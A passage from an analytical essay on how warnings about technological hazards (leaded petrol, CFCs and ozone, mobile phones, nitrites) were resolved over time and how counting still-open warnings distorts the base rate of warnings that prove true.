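Howell's committee wrote that it had studied few people for a short time, and that conditions might be very different if the fuel became widespread. It had found slight storage of lead in some of the men. It warned that longer experience might show that even this led to lead poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The committee said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for money from Congress so that the Public Health Service could continue it.

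Congress and the Public Health Service never did the follow-up work that the committee had asked for. Robert Kehoe, a scientist employed by the industry, took over the research and wrote that there was no need to repeat such extensive studies at public expense because the committee had found no immediate danger. Henderson's warning was still unresolved in 1926, after two years of evidence, but officials treated it as refuted. In 1959, when the Ethyl Corporation wanted to put more lead in petrol, the Public Health Service raised no objection, although its advisers regretted that nobody in government had done the follow-up work.

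### Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe was the leading American expert on lead for about forty years, and he had more data than anyone else. He found lead in nearly everyone he tested, including people in a remote Mexican village with few cars, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. In long experiments, he fed volunteers measured amounts of lead and found that they came to excrete roughly as much as they took in. He saw no lead poisoning in workers with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood. He argued that because most of the public was far below that threshold, exhaust from leaded petrol was not hurting them.

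Every step of Kehoe's argument relied on real measurements, and the idea of a threshold was reasonable, because many substances are harmless in small amounts. But he counted only illness that a doctor could recognise in an adult. A threshold for convulsions or palsy does not show whether a smaller dose slows a child's learning. The evidence from Mexico was also weak, because villagers could get lead from their dishes and food.

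Henderson had noticed a similar problem in 1925. Kehoe had reported finding lead in his control animals, which were supposed to have none, and Henderson thought it had escaped from the tetraethyl lead in the same laboratory. A contaminated comparison group makes the exposed group look more normal than it should. In time the whole American population was contaminated with lead, so it had the same flaw as a comparison group.

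Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, had learned to keep his laboratory exceptionally clean because stray lead ruined his samples. In 1965, his *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* estimated natural lead levels from the amounts in rocks, soil and seawater. It concluded that Americans had about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as people would have without industry. Kehoe had called these levels normal because they were common.

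Patterson's estimate did not prove that anyone was ill. Critics complained that a geochemist was making claims about medicine, and his comparison depended on a long chain of assumptions about how lead moves from rock into people. He and two colleagues supported the estimate in 1969 with measurements of old snow from Greenland, which showed that lead levels had risen more than two-hundredfold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940. These results made it very hard to argue that high exposure was natural, but whether it was harmful remained a medical question.

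### Lower test scores and falling blood lead

The US Environmental Protection Agency acted on leaded petrol before the best evidence was available. In November 1973 it concluded that lead from car exhaust posed a significant risk to the health of city dwellers, especially children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Ethyl Corporation sued, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule and said that a significant risk was enough.

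The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a much better test of low-level harm in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 1979. They asked young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston for their milk teeth, because lead builds up in teeth over years, while lead in the blood mainly reflects recent exposure. Of 3,329 eligible children, 2,335 handed in at least one tooth. The researchers then gave psychological tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low ones. None had symptoms that a doctor would have diagnosed as lead poisoning.

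The high-lead children had an average IQ of 102.1, against 106.6 for the low-lead group. They also did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech. Teachers who did not know the lead results rated 2,146 pupils and reported distractible or disorganised behaviour more often in those with higher tooth lead.

Doctors had missed the difference of 4.5 points partly because it is invisible in any one child, but its effect across a population is large. If IQ scores have an average of 100 and follow the usual bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70. Moving the whole curve down by 4.5 points raises that share to about 4.5 per cent.

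Needleman's critics pointed out that lead exposure tends to go with poverty, which also lowers test scores. He had adjusted for parents' education and IQ, among other things, but critics disputed his choices, and in 1983 an EPA panel said that his results neither supported nor refuted the claim. He reanalysed the data, and studies elsewhere followed children from birth. In its 1986 scientific review, the EPA accepted that lead could harm children's development at levels far below Kehoe's threshold. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven of these long-running studies, covering 1,333 children. IQ fell by about 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but by only another 1.9 points as it rose from 10 to 20, so the loss per microgram was greatest in the range that Kehoe had considered safest.

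None of this work could separate petrol from old paint as the source. The evidence that did so came from national health surveys taken as leaded petrol went out of use. Between 1976 and 1980 the average blood lead of Americans fell by 37 per cent, while the amount of lead in petrol fell by about half. The average for people aged 1 to 74 was 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the 1976 to 1980 survey and 2.8 in the 1988 to 1991 survey. Food companies were also giving up lead solder in cans, so petrol did not account for all of the drop. But old house paint, which was still on the walls, would not easily explain such a fast fall across the whole population.

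Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 95 years after the committee's report. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

The lag depends on what counts as proof. It is 48 years from the conference to the EPA's 1973 finding, but a strict scorer could object that the agency had found only a risk and wait for its 1986 review, which makes the lag 61 years. The warning's central claim, that lead from exhaust would damage the public's health, was right. A scorer could still fairly object to calling the warning a complete success, because Henderson and Hamilton mostly had recognisable lead poisoning in mind, and the harm that researchers eventually measured was much subtler. However, Henderson had said that the harm would build up slowly and go unnoticed, and the committee had specifically raised the possibility of less obvious disease.

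### A warning that began with chemistry

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs for refrigerators in the late 1920s. CFCs were not flammable and had low toxicity, so they were much safer than the gases they replaced. Commercial production began about 1931. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured one of these compounds in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and found that it was accumulating.

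Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, asked where it would go. Their paper in *Nature* in June 1974 argued that CFCs were too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere and would drift up to the stratosphere over decades. There, strong ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine atoms, which attack ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

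Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom that starts the first reaction comes out of the second unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound. Since CFCs last for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped making them.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, called for more research and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were a hazard. The United States still banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden brought in similar restrictions around the same time. Manufacturers of deodorant and hairspray had cheap substitutes, but refrigeration was harder to change and continued to use CFCs.

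### Forecasts that rose and then fell

The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued at roughly their 1970s rate.

| Report | Predicted eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7 per cent (range 2 to 20) |
| 1979 | about 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

Forecasts of ozone loss changed mostly because of laboratory measurements of how fast particular reactions run. In 1977 chemists found that one reaction ran much faster than they had thought. That reaction produces a molecule that frees chlorine from a harmless compound, so the predicted loss more than doubled. Later measurements showed that other reactions removed the same molecule faster than previously thought, leaving more chlorine in the harmless compound, and the forecast fell again.

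In 1984 the warning looked weaker than it had five years earlier. The official estimate of ozone loss had dropped by more than three-quarters, and CFC production, which had declined after the spray-can bans, was rising again. Yet no one had found a fault in the central claim that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. The forecasts had changed because the amount of damage depended on dozens of other reactions. A scorer who treated a smaller forecast as partial refutation would have confused the size of the harm with whether it existed.

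All four estimates also wrongly assumed that the important reactions took place between gases, and their ranges did not cover this error. In the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of ice and acid particles form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the particles' surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can activate. When the sun returns in spring, ozone disappears within weeks, a loss that no assessment had predicted. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the UN's ozone treaties, notes that a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex keeps the cold air in place while this happens.

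### The hole over Antarctica

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone loss over Antarctica in *Nature* in May 1985. British scientists had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s, using an instrument designed in the 1920s. The October average had been around 300 Dobson units for many years but was close to 200 by 1984. NASA satellites had also recorded very low values, but the processing software flagged them as probable errors, and the NASA team was still checking them when the British paper came out.

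The Halley Bay readings showed that ozone was disappearing, but not why. Some scientists thought the atmosphere's circulation had changed, so that ozone-poor air was rising from below. Others suspected nitrogen compounds created during a peak in the Sun's activity. These explanations made different predictions, so researchers could test them by flying into the hole. Rising air should carry up gases from near the ground, and the solar theory required unusually high levels of nitrogen compounds. If chlorine was responsible, the air should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above.

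In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew two aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the polar vortex. They found that the air had been sinking and that active nitrogen compounds were scarce, which ruled out both rival theories of the ozone hole's main cause. Chlorine monoxide was abundant. On the flight of 16 September, its level rose sharply as the aircraft entered the hole, and ozone fell at almost exactly the same points.

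On the same day, governments meeting in Canada adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators did not wait for the aircraft results. The following March, an international panel of more than 100 scientists, organised by NASA, concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole and found smaller ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, and governments later strengthened the treaty to end nearly all CFC production.

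The panel's finding of March 1988 is the accepted proof, which gives a lag of 14 years. Using the National Academy's 1976 report instead would give a lag of only two years, since the Academy already accepted that CFCs would reduce ozone. But the Academy was endorsing a calculation of future loss, and no scientific body confirmed that the loss was happening until 12 years later.

### Why the proof came quickly

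Molina and Rowland's warning set out a mechanism, and other chemists could test each part of it straight away. They could measure how fast chlorine reacts with ozone in a laboratory, and use balloons to look for chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. Henderson had good general reasons to think exhaust lead was dangerous, but he could not calculate what a given amount would do to a child's brain. Industry also makes practically all CFCs, so nobody could mistake those in the air for a natural background, as Kehoe had done with lead in the blood.

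The Halley Bay record mattered just as much because it went back almost three decades, so when ozone fell, scientists had an earlier normal level for comparison. By contrast, the United States had no national survey of blood lead until the 1970s, by which time Americans had been breathing lead from petrol for half a century.

Scientists could also use ozone loss as a proxy for illness, because everyone agreed that less ozone meant more ultraviolet light and that more ultraviolet light was harmful. Ultraviolet light causes skin cancer and cataracts, but both can take decades to develop and both have been common for as long as doctors have kept records. If the standard of proof had been extra cancers among people living under thinner ozone, the warning would have remained unresolved well past 1988.

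Luck also helped, because the most persuasive evidence for the warning was the Antarctic hole, which those who issued it had not foreseen. Without the hole, researchers would have had to distinguish a decline of a few per cent from natural variation in ozone elsewhere. They would probably have managed it eventually, but not by 1988.

### Recovery and its moving dates

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years, and the latest full report is from 2022. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, that report projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary for the new assessment, with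 the core report due at the end of the year.

These dates have moved before. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a related measure, the combined ozone-depleting strength of the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The 2006 assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 level in 2049, and the 2022 assessment projected 2066. Part of this 17-year delay came from better estimates of how long the gases survive, and part from higher than expected leaks from old equipment and from factories that use ozone-depleting chemicals to make other products.

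The treaty exempts that factory use because its drafters expected little to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the assumed loss was 0.5 per cent of production, that the real figure is now about 3.6 per cent, and that the use itself grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leaks at the current rate could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). From this, Down To Earth derives a recovery date of about 2073, apparently by adding seven years to the 2066 date for chlorine and bromine. The 2073 date should therefore not be compared with WMO's 2040 date for ozone itself.

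The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum shortage of ozone more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The amount of chlorine had barely changed, but the polar vortex was unusually strong in 2026 and kept the ozone cold and trapped for longer.

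### The harm that did not happen

Molina and Rowland were right about what CFCs do, but governments acted and prevented the worst of what they feared. This averted harm is awkward to score because the warning helped prevent the events that would have confirmed it most clearly. Anyone who checked only whether most of the ozone layer had vanished would mark the warning false.

Scientists estimate how much damage the Montreal Protocol prevented by comparing two runs of an atmospheric model. One run uses actual CFC emissions, so they can check its results against ozone measurements. The other leaves out the treaty and lets emissions keep growing. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published the best-known version in 2009. In their run without regulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By then, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more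 than doubled at northern middle latitudes in summer. Using a different chain of models, the EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

The chemistry in such models is fairly secure, because the same equations reproduce the ozone losses that did occur. The assumptions about human behaviour are much less secure. Newman's team assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3 per cent a year, which multiplies yearly production by ten over the 78 years from 1987 to 2065. At 1 per cent a year, it would only double. Governments are also unlikely to have done nothing for decades while the ozone layer collapsed. The 67 per cent figure is therefore a good estimate of what unlimited growth would have done, but probably too high for what would have happened without this particular treaty.

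More modest comparisons avoid most of that problem. Newman told reporters that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak level of 2000. Its maximum was 10.5 million square miles, so the decline in these chemicals since 2000 had reduced it by roughly a tenth. This comparison leaves out the growth that the treaty prevented before 2000, but it depends very little on guesses about what people would have done without it.

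### Dates and lags

The first row for each warning gives its main lag, and the other rows show how much the lag changes with a different start or end date.

| Warning | Exposure begins | First warning | Accepted proof | First lasting controls | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from exhaust harms the public | 1923 | 1925 | 1973 (EPA finding) | 1973 | at least 48 years |
| The same, from Clark's private letter | 1923 | 1922 | 1973 | 1973 | 51 years |
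| The same, to the EPA's review of low-level harm | 1923 | 1925 | 1986 | 1973 | 61 years |
| CFCs destroy ozone | about 1931 | 1974 | 1988 (international panel) | 1978 | 14 years |
| The same, to the first official forecast | about 1931 | 1974 | 1976 | 1978 | 2 years |

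## What happens to a base rate when open warnings are dropped, called false or called true

The warning about cigarettes stayed open for at least 18 years and the one about leaded petrol for 48. Anyone compiling a base rate in those decades had to leave such warnings out, count them as false or count them as true. When many warnings are open, that choice can change the base rate by more than 50 percentage points.

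### Three counting rules

Let V be the number of warnings vindicated by the date of scoring, R the number refuted and O the number still open, so that the total is N = V + R + O. The share of warnings that appear to be true is then

V / (V + R) if the scorer drops the open warnings,

V / N if the scorer calls them false,

(V + O) / N if the scorer calls them true.

People rarely say how they count open warnings. Those who argue that most predicted disasters never arrived are usually counting them as false, while those who believe every warning until it is disproved are counting them as true. Dropping open warnings is less neutral than it looks, because it gives the right base rate only if they will prove true as often as the resolved ones did.

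Suppose 100 warnings are all 20 years old and 40 of them are true, so the correct base rate is 40 per cent, although nobody can know that yet. Official bodies have confirmed 12 of the true ones and ruled out 36 of the 60 false ones. Of the 52 that remain open, 28 are true and 24 are false. Dropping the open warnings gives a base rate of 12 out of 48, or 25 per cent. Calling them false gives 12 per cent, and calling them true gives 64 per cent.

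Now suppose that harms in the same 100 warnings are easier to confirm than to rule out. After 20 years, official bodies have confirmed 24 of the true warnings but ruled out only 6 of the false ones. Dropping the open warnings gives 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent, which is twice the true rate of 40 per cent.

| | Refutation comes sooner | Vindication comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Vindicated | 12 | 24 |
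| Refuted | 36 | 6 |
| Open | 52 | 70 |
| Base rate, open warnings dropped | 25% | 80% |
| Base rate, open warnings called false | 12% | 24% |
| Base rate, open warnings called true | 64% | 94% |
| Share actually true | 40% | 40% |

The error from dropping open warnings has a simple form. Let π be the share of all the warnings that are true, a the share of true warnings that official bodies have confirmed so far, and b the share of false warnings that they have ruled out. The ratio of vindicated to refuted warnings is

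V / R = [π / (1 − π)] × (a / b).

In the first version of the example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, so dropping the open warnings halves the estimated odds that a warning is true. In the second, a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, so dropping them multiplies the estimated odds by six. The method gives the correct odds only when a equals b. A scorer can't check whether they are equal from the tally, because a and b depend on how many of the open warnings are true.

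Either true warnings or false ones can be resolved first. In 1976 American health officials feared that a strain of swine flu found at an army base in New Jersey would return the next winter as an epidemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. That warning concerned a virus, not a technology, but it shows how quickly a prediction tied to a particular season can fail. By contrast, scientists accepted within four years that asbestos causes mesothelioma, while a false warning about an equally slow harm could have taken decades to disprove.

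If the scorer assumes nothing about the open warnings, the share of warnings that are true could lie anywhere between V/N and (V + O)/N, or from 12 to 64 per cent in the first version of the example. The width of this range is the share of warnings that are open, so collecting more warnings of the same age does not narrow it. The scorer can narrow it only by getting more verdicts or by assuming something about how quickly true and false warnings get them, as statistical corrections do.

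### Scoring the four historical cases at four dates

The main warnings about asbestos, cigarettes, leaded petrol and CFCs all proved true, so the correct base rate for this group is always 100 per cent. The table gives each warning's status at the end of the year and the base rate under each rule, using the dates of accepted proof given earlier.

| | 1930 | 1955 | 1975 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
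| Asbestos scars the lungs | Vindicated | Vindicated | Vindicated | Vindicated |
| Cigarettes cause lung cancer | Not yet issued | Open | Vindicated | Vindicated |
| Lead from exhaust harms the public | Open | Open | Vindicated | Vindicated |
| CFCs destroy ozone | Not yet issued | Not yet issued | Open | Vindicated |
| Open warnings dropped | 100% (1 of 1) | 100% (1 of 1) | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% (4 of 4) |
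| Open warnings called false | 50% (1 of 2) | 33% (1 of 3) | 75% (3 of 4) | 100% (4 of 4) |
| Open warnings called true | 100% (2 of 2) | 100% (3 of 3) | 100% (4 of 4) | 100% (4 of 4) |

Dropping the open warnings works perfectly here only because historians remember these four cases for having come true, so the group contains no false warnings. When open warnings are called false, the base rate falls from 50 per cent in 1930 to 33 per cent in 1955, although no warning failed in that time. It falls because Müller added a new warning in 1939. Under this rule, a burst of new warnings lowers the base rate even if they all later come true.

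In 1929, a year before the first column, the asbestos and lead warnings were both open. Dropping them would have left no cases from which to calculate a base rate. The rate could have been anything from 0 per cent, if both were called false, to 100 per cent, if both were called true.

The range is also reliable only if the verdicts behind it are correct, and calling a warning refuted too early distorts a tally more than leaving it open. After the Surgeon General's committee reported in 1926, officials treated the warning about leaded petrol as refuted. A scorer who accepted their reading in 1930 would have had one vindicated warning, one refuted and none open. All three rules would then have given the same wrong rate of 50 per cent, with no sign of uncertainty.

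### Four confirmed false alarms out of 88

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and confirmed that description in only four. Hansen and Tickner returned to the same cases in 2013 and concluded that fear of such mistakes is "misplaced" and should not stop governments from taking precautions.

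| Category | Cases | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Evidence uncertain or disputed |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had ignored other harms from the same source |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting on one risk could create another |
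| False positive | 4 | A government acted, and there is high confidence that the risk was not real |

The four confirmed false alarms make up less than 5 per cent of the 88 cases. But if all 32 undecided cases eventually proved harmless, and governments had regulated every one, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 per cent. Hansen and Tickner showed that few false alarms on the list had been confirmed, which is a weaker finding than that there were few.

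The share of warnings counted as true also depends on how the open cases are handled. The simplest calculation sets aside the 24 unregulated, too-narrow and trade-off cases, and treats the 28 real risks as vindicated, the four false positives as refuted and the 32 undecided cases as open. Dropping the open cases gives a share of 88 per cent, calling them false gives 44 per cent, and calling them true gives 94 per cent.

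Some of the unregulated alarms arguably belong in the count too, because whether a government acted doesn't determine whether a warning was right. They include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. If all 11 count as refuted, the three figures become 65, 37 and 80 per cent. That probably goes too far, since one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of the women who used it.

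Two of the four confirmed false alarms would not count as warnings about technology. One was the swine flu programme, and the other was a 1971 decision by the US Department of Agriculture to have more maize planted because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. The remaining two alarms were about saccharin and food irradiation. After concerns about irradiation arose in the late 1960s, American regulators approved no new uses of it until the early 1980s. A World Health Organization (WHO) review in 1981 found food treated with doses below 10 kilograys safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner judged the alarm about irradiation false only for consumers, because they found no similar evidence of safety for the workers who carry it out.

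### How hard it is to prove that a harm is absent

Hansen and Tickner required "high confidence" of "no harm" before counting a warning as a false alarm, so a case usually could not count as one if expert panels disagreed. This guards against declaring a slow poison safe too early, as happened with leaded petrol. But it also leaves few refuted warnings, so dropping the open cases makes warnings look more reliable than they are.

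The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, is an extreme example. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, it had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". It abolished the category in 2019. A scorer who relied only on IARC's categories could now count a cancer warning as true but never as false. In the formula above, b would be zero, and the base rate after dropping the open cases would be 100 per cent, however many of the warnings were actually false.

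Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and colleagues also set the bar for a "real" risk far too low by treating assumptions as evidence. Regulators sometimes deliberately overestimate danger to be safe, for instance, and Cox argued that Hansen and colleagues took such estimates as true values. In his view, they also took assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as a sign that fears about dioxin were justified, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. Criteria like these can label a harmless thing a real risk, which would be another reason the study found so few false alarms.

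Cox's objection mainly affects the lower end of the range. If ten of the 28 real risks should be counted as open, calling the open cases false gives 28 per cent rather than 44. Dropping them still gives 82 per cent, so a scorer who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the change. Hansen and his colleagues published a reply to Cox. Hansen and Tickner later accepted that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but were confident that confirmed false alarms would remain few.

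### What the list can measure

Even if every label were correct, the 88 cases could not supply a base rate for warnings in general. The researchers searched for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and most of the cases came from four books by authors who thought that many health fears were exaggerated or mistaken. Warnings got onto the list because somebody had called them false, so the list leaves out both true and false warnings that nobody disputed.

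The list does measure how often such accusations are correct. At least 28 of the 88 were wrong by Hansen and Tickner's standard, and some of those were wrong by any standard. Bast and colleagues included ozone depletion in a 1994 book on exaggerated environmental fears, six years after an international panel accepted that man-made chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Another critic on the list disputed the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

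### The sceptics' side

The sceptics have a better case on some of the other reclassified warnings, including the one about acid rain. Bast and colleagues, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, had argued that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. A US government research programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains. On that evidence, Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk, and they are right that some harm occurred. But the verdict depends on which warning the scorer records. A prediction that forests would die across the country was mostly wrong, and a sceptic who rejected it was mostly right.

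The case for reclassifying nuclear power is weaker. John Graham, a specialist in risk analysis, argued that excessive caution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had stopped the building of reactors and left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that accidents and waste are dangerous, which is fair, and that nuclear electricity is expensive. The expense helps explain why companies stopped ordering reactors, but it has no bearing on whether warnings about radiation were true.

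During the vaccine scare, many British parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine for their children and vaccination rates fell, although no health agency had restricted it. Roger Bate, one of the critics, argued that this kind of alarm harms and sometimes kills children. False warnings can therefore do harm without leading to any regulation, and a study limited to regulation will miss that harm.

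Hansen and Tickner also suggest that companies and friendly think tanks deliberately spread claims of over-regulation, which might explain why so many of the claims fail. The tobacco documents make this plausible for some claims. But it doesn't help to score a particular case, because a paid critic can still be right that a product is harmless.

### Mobile phones and brain tumours

The label on a warning can change with time, as it did for mobile phones. In 1998 Lieberman and Kwon, of the American Council on Science and Health, counted phones among the "greatest unfounded health scares". Hansen and Tickner later moved them to the undecided group because the studies had gaps, including on long-term use, some experiments had found effects on cells that nobody could interpret, and much research was still under way.

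In 2011 IARC classified radiofrequency fields, the kind that phones emit, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". According to *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, IARC relied mainly on one study that followed phone users over time and five that compared people with and without tumours. One influential comparison, Interphone, covered 13 countries and found essentially no overall increase in risk, but a small increase among the people who had spent the most time on calls. That classification is well short of accepted proof, so the warning stayed open.

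The evidence has since moved strongly against it. WHO commissioned a set of reviews in 2019, and the one on human cancer appeared in 2024. Elwood and Karipidis (2026), in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization’s programme*, report that the 2024 review covered 63 studies and found no increased risk of brain cancer from mobile phones. The reviewers had "moderate" confidence in this result. Their grading system allows no higher level for studies of this kind, because nobody can assign people to use phones for decades. Elwood and Karipidis both worked on the review, so they are not independent judges of it.

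Cancer registries provide a separate check. Phone use became almost universal in New Zealand by 2006, and the rate of glioma, a common type of brain cancer, fell slightly among people aged 10 to 69 between 1995 and 2020. Elwood and Karipidis say these figures reasonably exclude a 15 per cent increase in risk for all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. The figures equally exclude a risk 2.5 times normal in the most exposed tenth of the population, which would also raise the total by 15 per cent. An increase of a few per cent could still go undetected.

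Large studies of individuals have found the same. A study published in 2024 followed more than 250,000 people and found no higher risk, according to Pappas in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*. An international study compared 899 young people with brain tumours to 1,910 without and also found no link to phone use.

Animal experiments are the main reason for remaining doubt. In 2018 a US government programme reported tumours in male rats exposed to phone-type radiation. A WHO-commissioned review of animal studies rated the evidence for two kinds of tumour in male rats as highly certain, although critics say it gave too much weight to isolated positive results. Teams in Japan and South Korea then repeated part of the American experiment. Microwave News (2026) reported that the Japanese team saw no "reproducible" effect on cancer in male rats. But the rats in the repeat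 received 4 watts per kilogram of body weight, while the American rats received up to 6, according to To Vima's *Αθώα τα κινητά, δεν προκαλούν καρκίνο* (2026). The repeat is therefore evidence against a danger at the lower dose, but it does not show that the American result was a mistake.

Critics have also attacked how the WHO-commissioned reviewers chose their evidence. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* says one review left out about 99.5 per cent of the relevant research. That review covered oxidative stress, a type of chemical damage to cells, so the complaint does little to weaken the findings on brain tumours in people.

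No consensus body has yet settled the question. A WHO task group still has to combine the separate reviews into an overall assessment. An advisory group has asked IARC to reassess radiofrequency fields in the second half of 2025–2029, according to EMF-Portal, a database of research on the subject. But the meetings announced in IARC (2026) run only to October 2027 and cover cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium. In September 2026 the US health department reopened the matter by asking people who believed their devices had harmed them to send in their stories. Such accounts cannot show whether phone users get more tumours than other people.

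By the strict definition, the warning about phones is still open at least 28 years after critics first listed it as a scare. A scorer using Hansen and Tickner's threshold of 67 per cent confidence could reasonably call it refuted today, at least for any risk large enough to show up in national cancer figures. Lieberman and Kwon were probably right about phones, but in 1998 they could not have had the long-term evidence to show it.

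### Nitrites in cured meat

Lieberman and Kwon also put nitrites on their list of unfounded scares, a judgement that looks worse now than when they made it. Producers add nitrites to bacon, ham and sausages to give colour and flavour and to stop the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists warned that nitrites could react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are known to cause cancer. The US government decided against a ban, largely because of the danger of botulism. In 1978 it told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the reaction.

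Within a year, nearly all American bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Hansen and Tickner classed the case as a trade-off between two risks and praised the response as sensible management. They added that the danger of banning nitrites did not make the worry about cancer unfounded.

In October 2015 IARC classified processed meat as carcinogenic to humans because it found sufficient evidence that it causes bowel cancer. It estimated that each 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk by about 18 per cent. The category describes how strong the evidence is, so it also includes tobacco, which is far more dangerous. The finding was about processed meat as a whole, and nitrites are one suspected cause, along with the iron compounds in red meat and substances formed by smoking and cooking.

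Later official reviews came closer to the original claim. The French food safety agency ANSES concluded in 2022 that bowel cancer was linked to exposure to nitrites and nitrates in processed meat. The following year the European Union lowered the amounts producers may add, with the new limits applying from October 2025.

The warning that eating cured meat causes cancer is therefore vindicated. The narrower warning that nitrites are responsible is probably best left open, although official opinion has moved towards it. The case also involves averted harm, since nitrosamines might have caused more cancers if producers had not changed their methods after 1978. The warning might then have been easier to confirm.

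The warnings about phones and nitrites came from the same sceptical book, and later evidence has strengthened one and weakened the other. Anyone who had called both false in 1998, or both true, would probably have been wrong about one.

### Mazur's 31 controversies

Allan Mazur avoided most of these difficulties by waiting. He started with public controversies that Edward Lawless had compiled for a 1977 book, including disputes about fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons testing. Lawless chose cases because they were controversial, before many of the outcomes were known, so the set is much closer to a fair sample of warnings than a list of alleged false alarms is. It still leaves out warnings that never attracted public attention, such as Lucy Deane's.

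Mazur judged these warnings, made from 1948 to 1971, after expert opinion had had 30 to 50 years to settle. Eighteen were valid, 13 were false and none were left open, so all three counting rules give the same base rate, 58 per cent.

That agreement may hide choices about which cases to count. Grantome, a database of research grants, has a summary of what appears to be Mazur's project, and it describes a collection of more than 40 cases. Some of the missing ones may have had nothing to do with health. But if Mazur left out ten because nobody could yet judge them, his 58 per cent would come from dropping open warnings. Calling all ten false would give 44 per cent (18 of 41), and calling them all true would give 68 per cent (28 of 41).

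Hansen and Tickner disagree with some of Mazur's verdicts. Their list of alleged false alarms includes seven of his cases, and they accepted none of the seven as a confirmed false positive. They labelled mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as real risks, and a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as undecided. With those three changes, Mazur's count would be 20 valid warnings, 10 false ones and one open, and the three rules would put the share of valid warnings between 65 and 68 per cent. After so many years, disagreement between scorers changes the result more than the treatment of open cases does, though by less than ten points.

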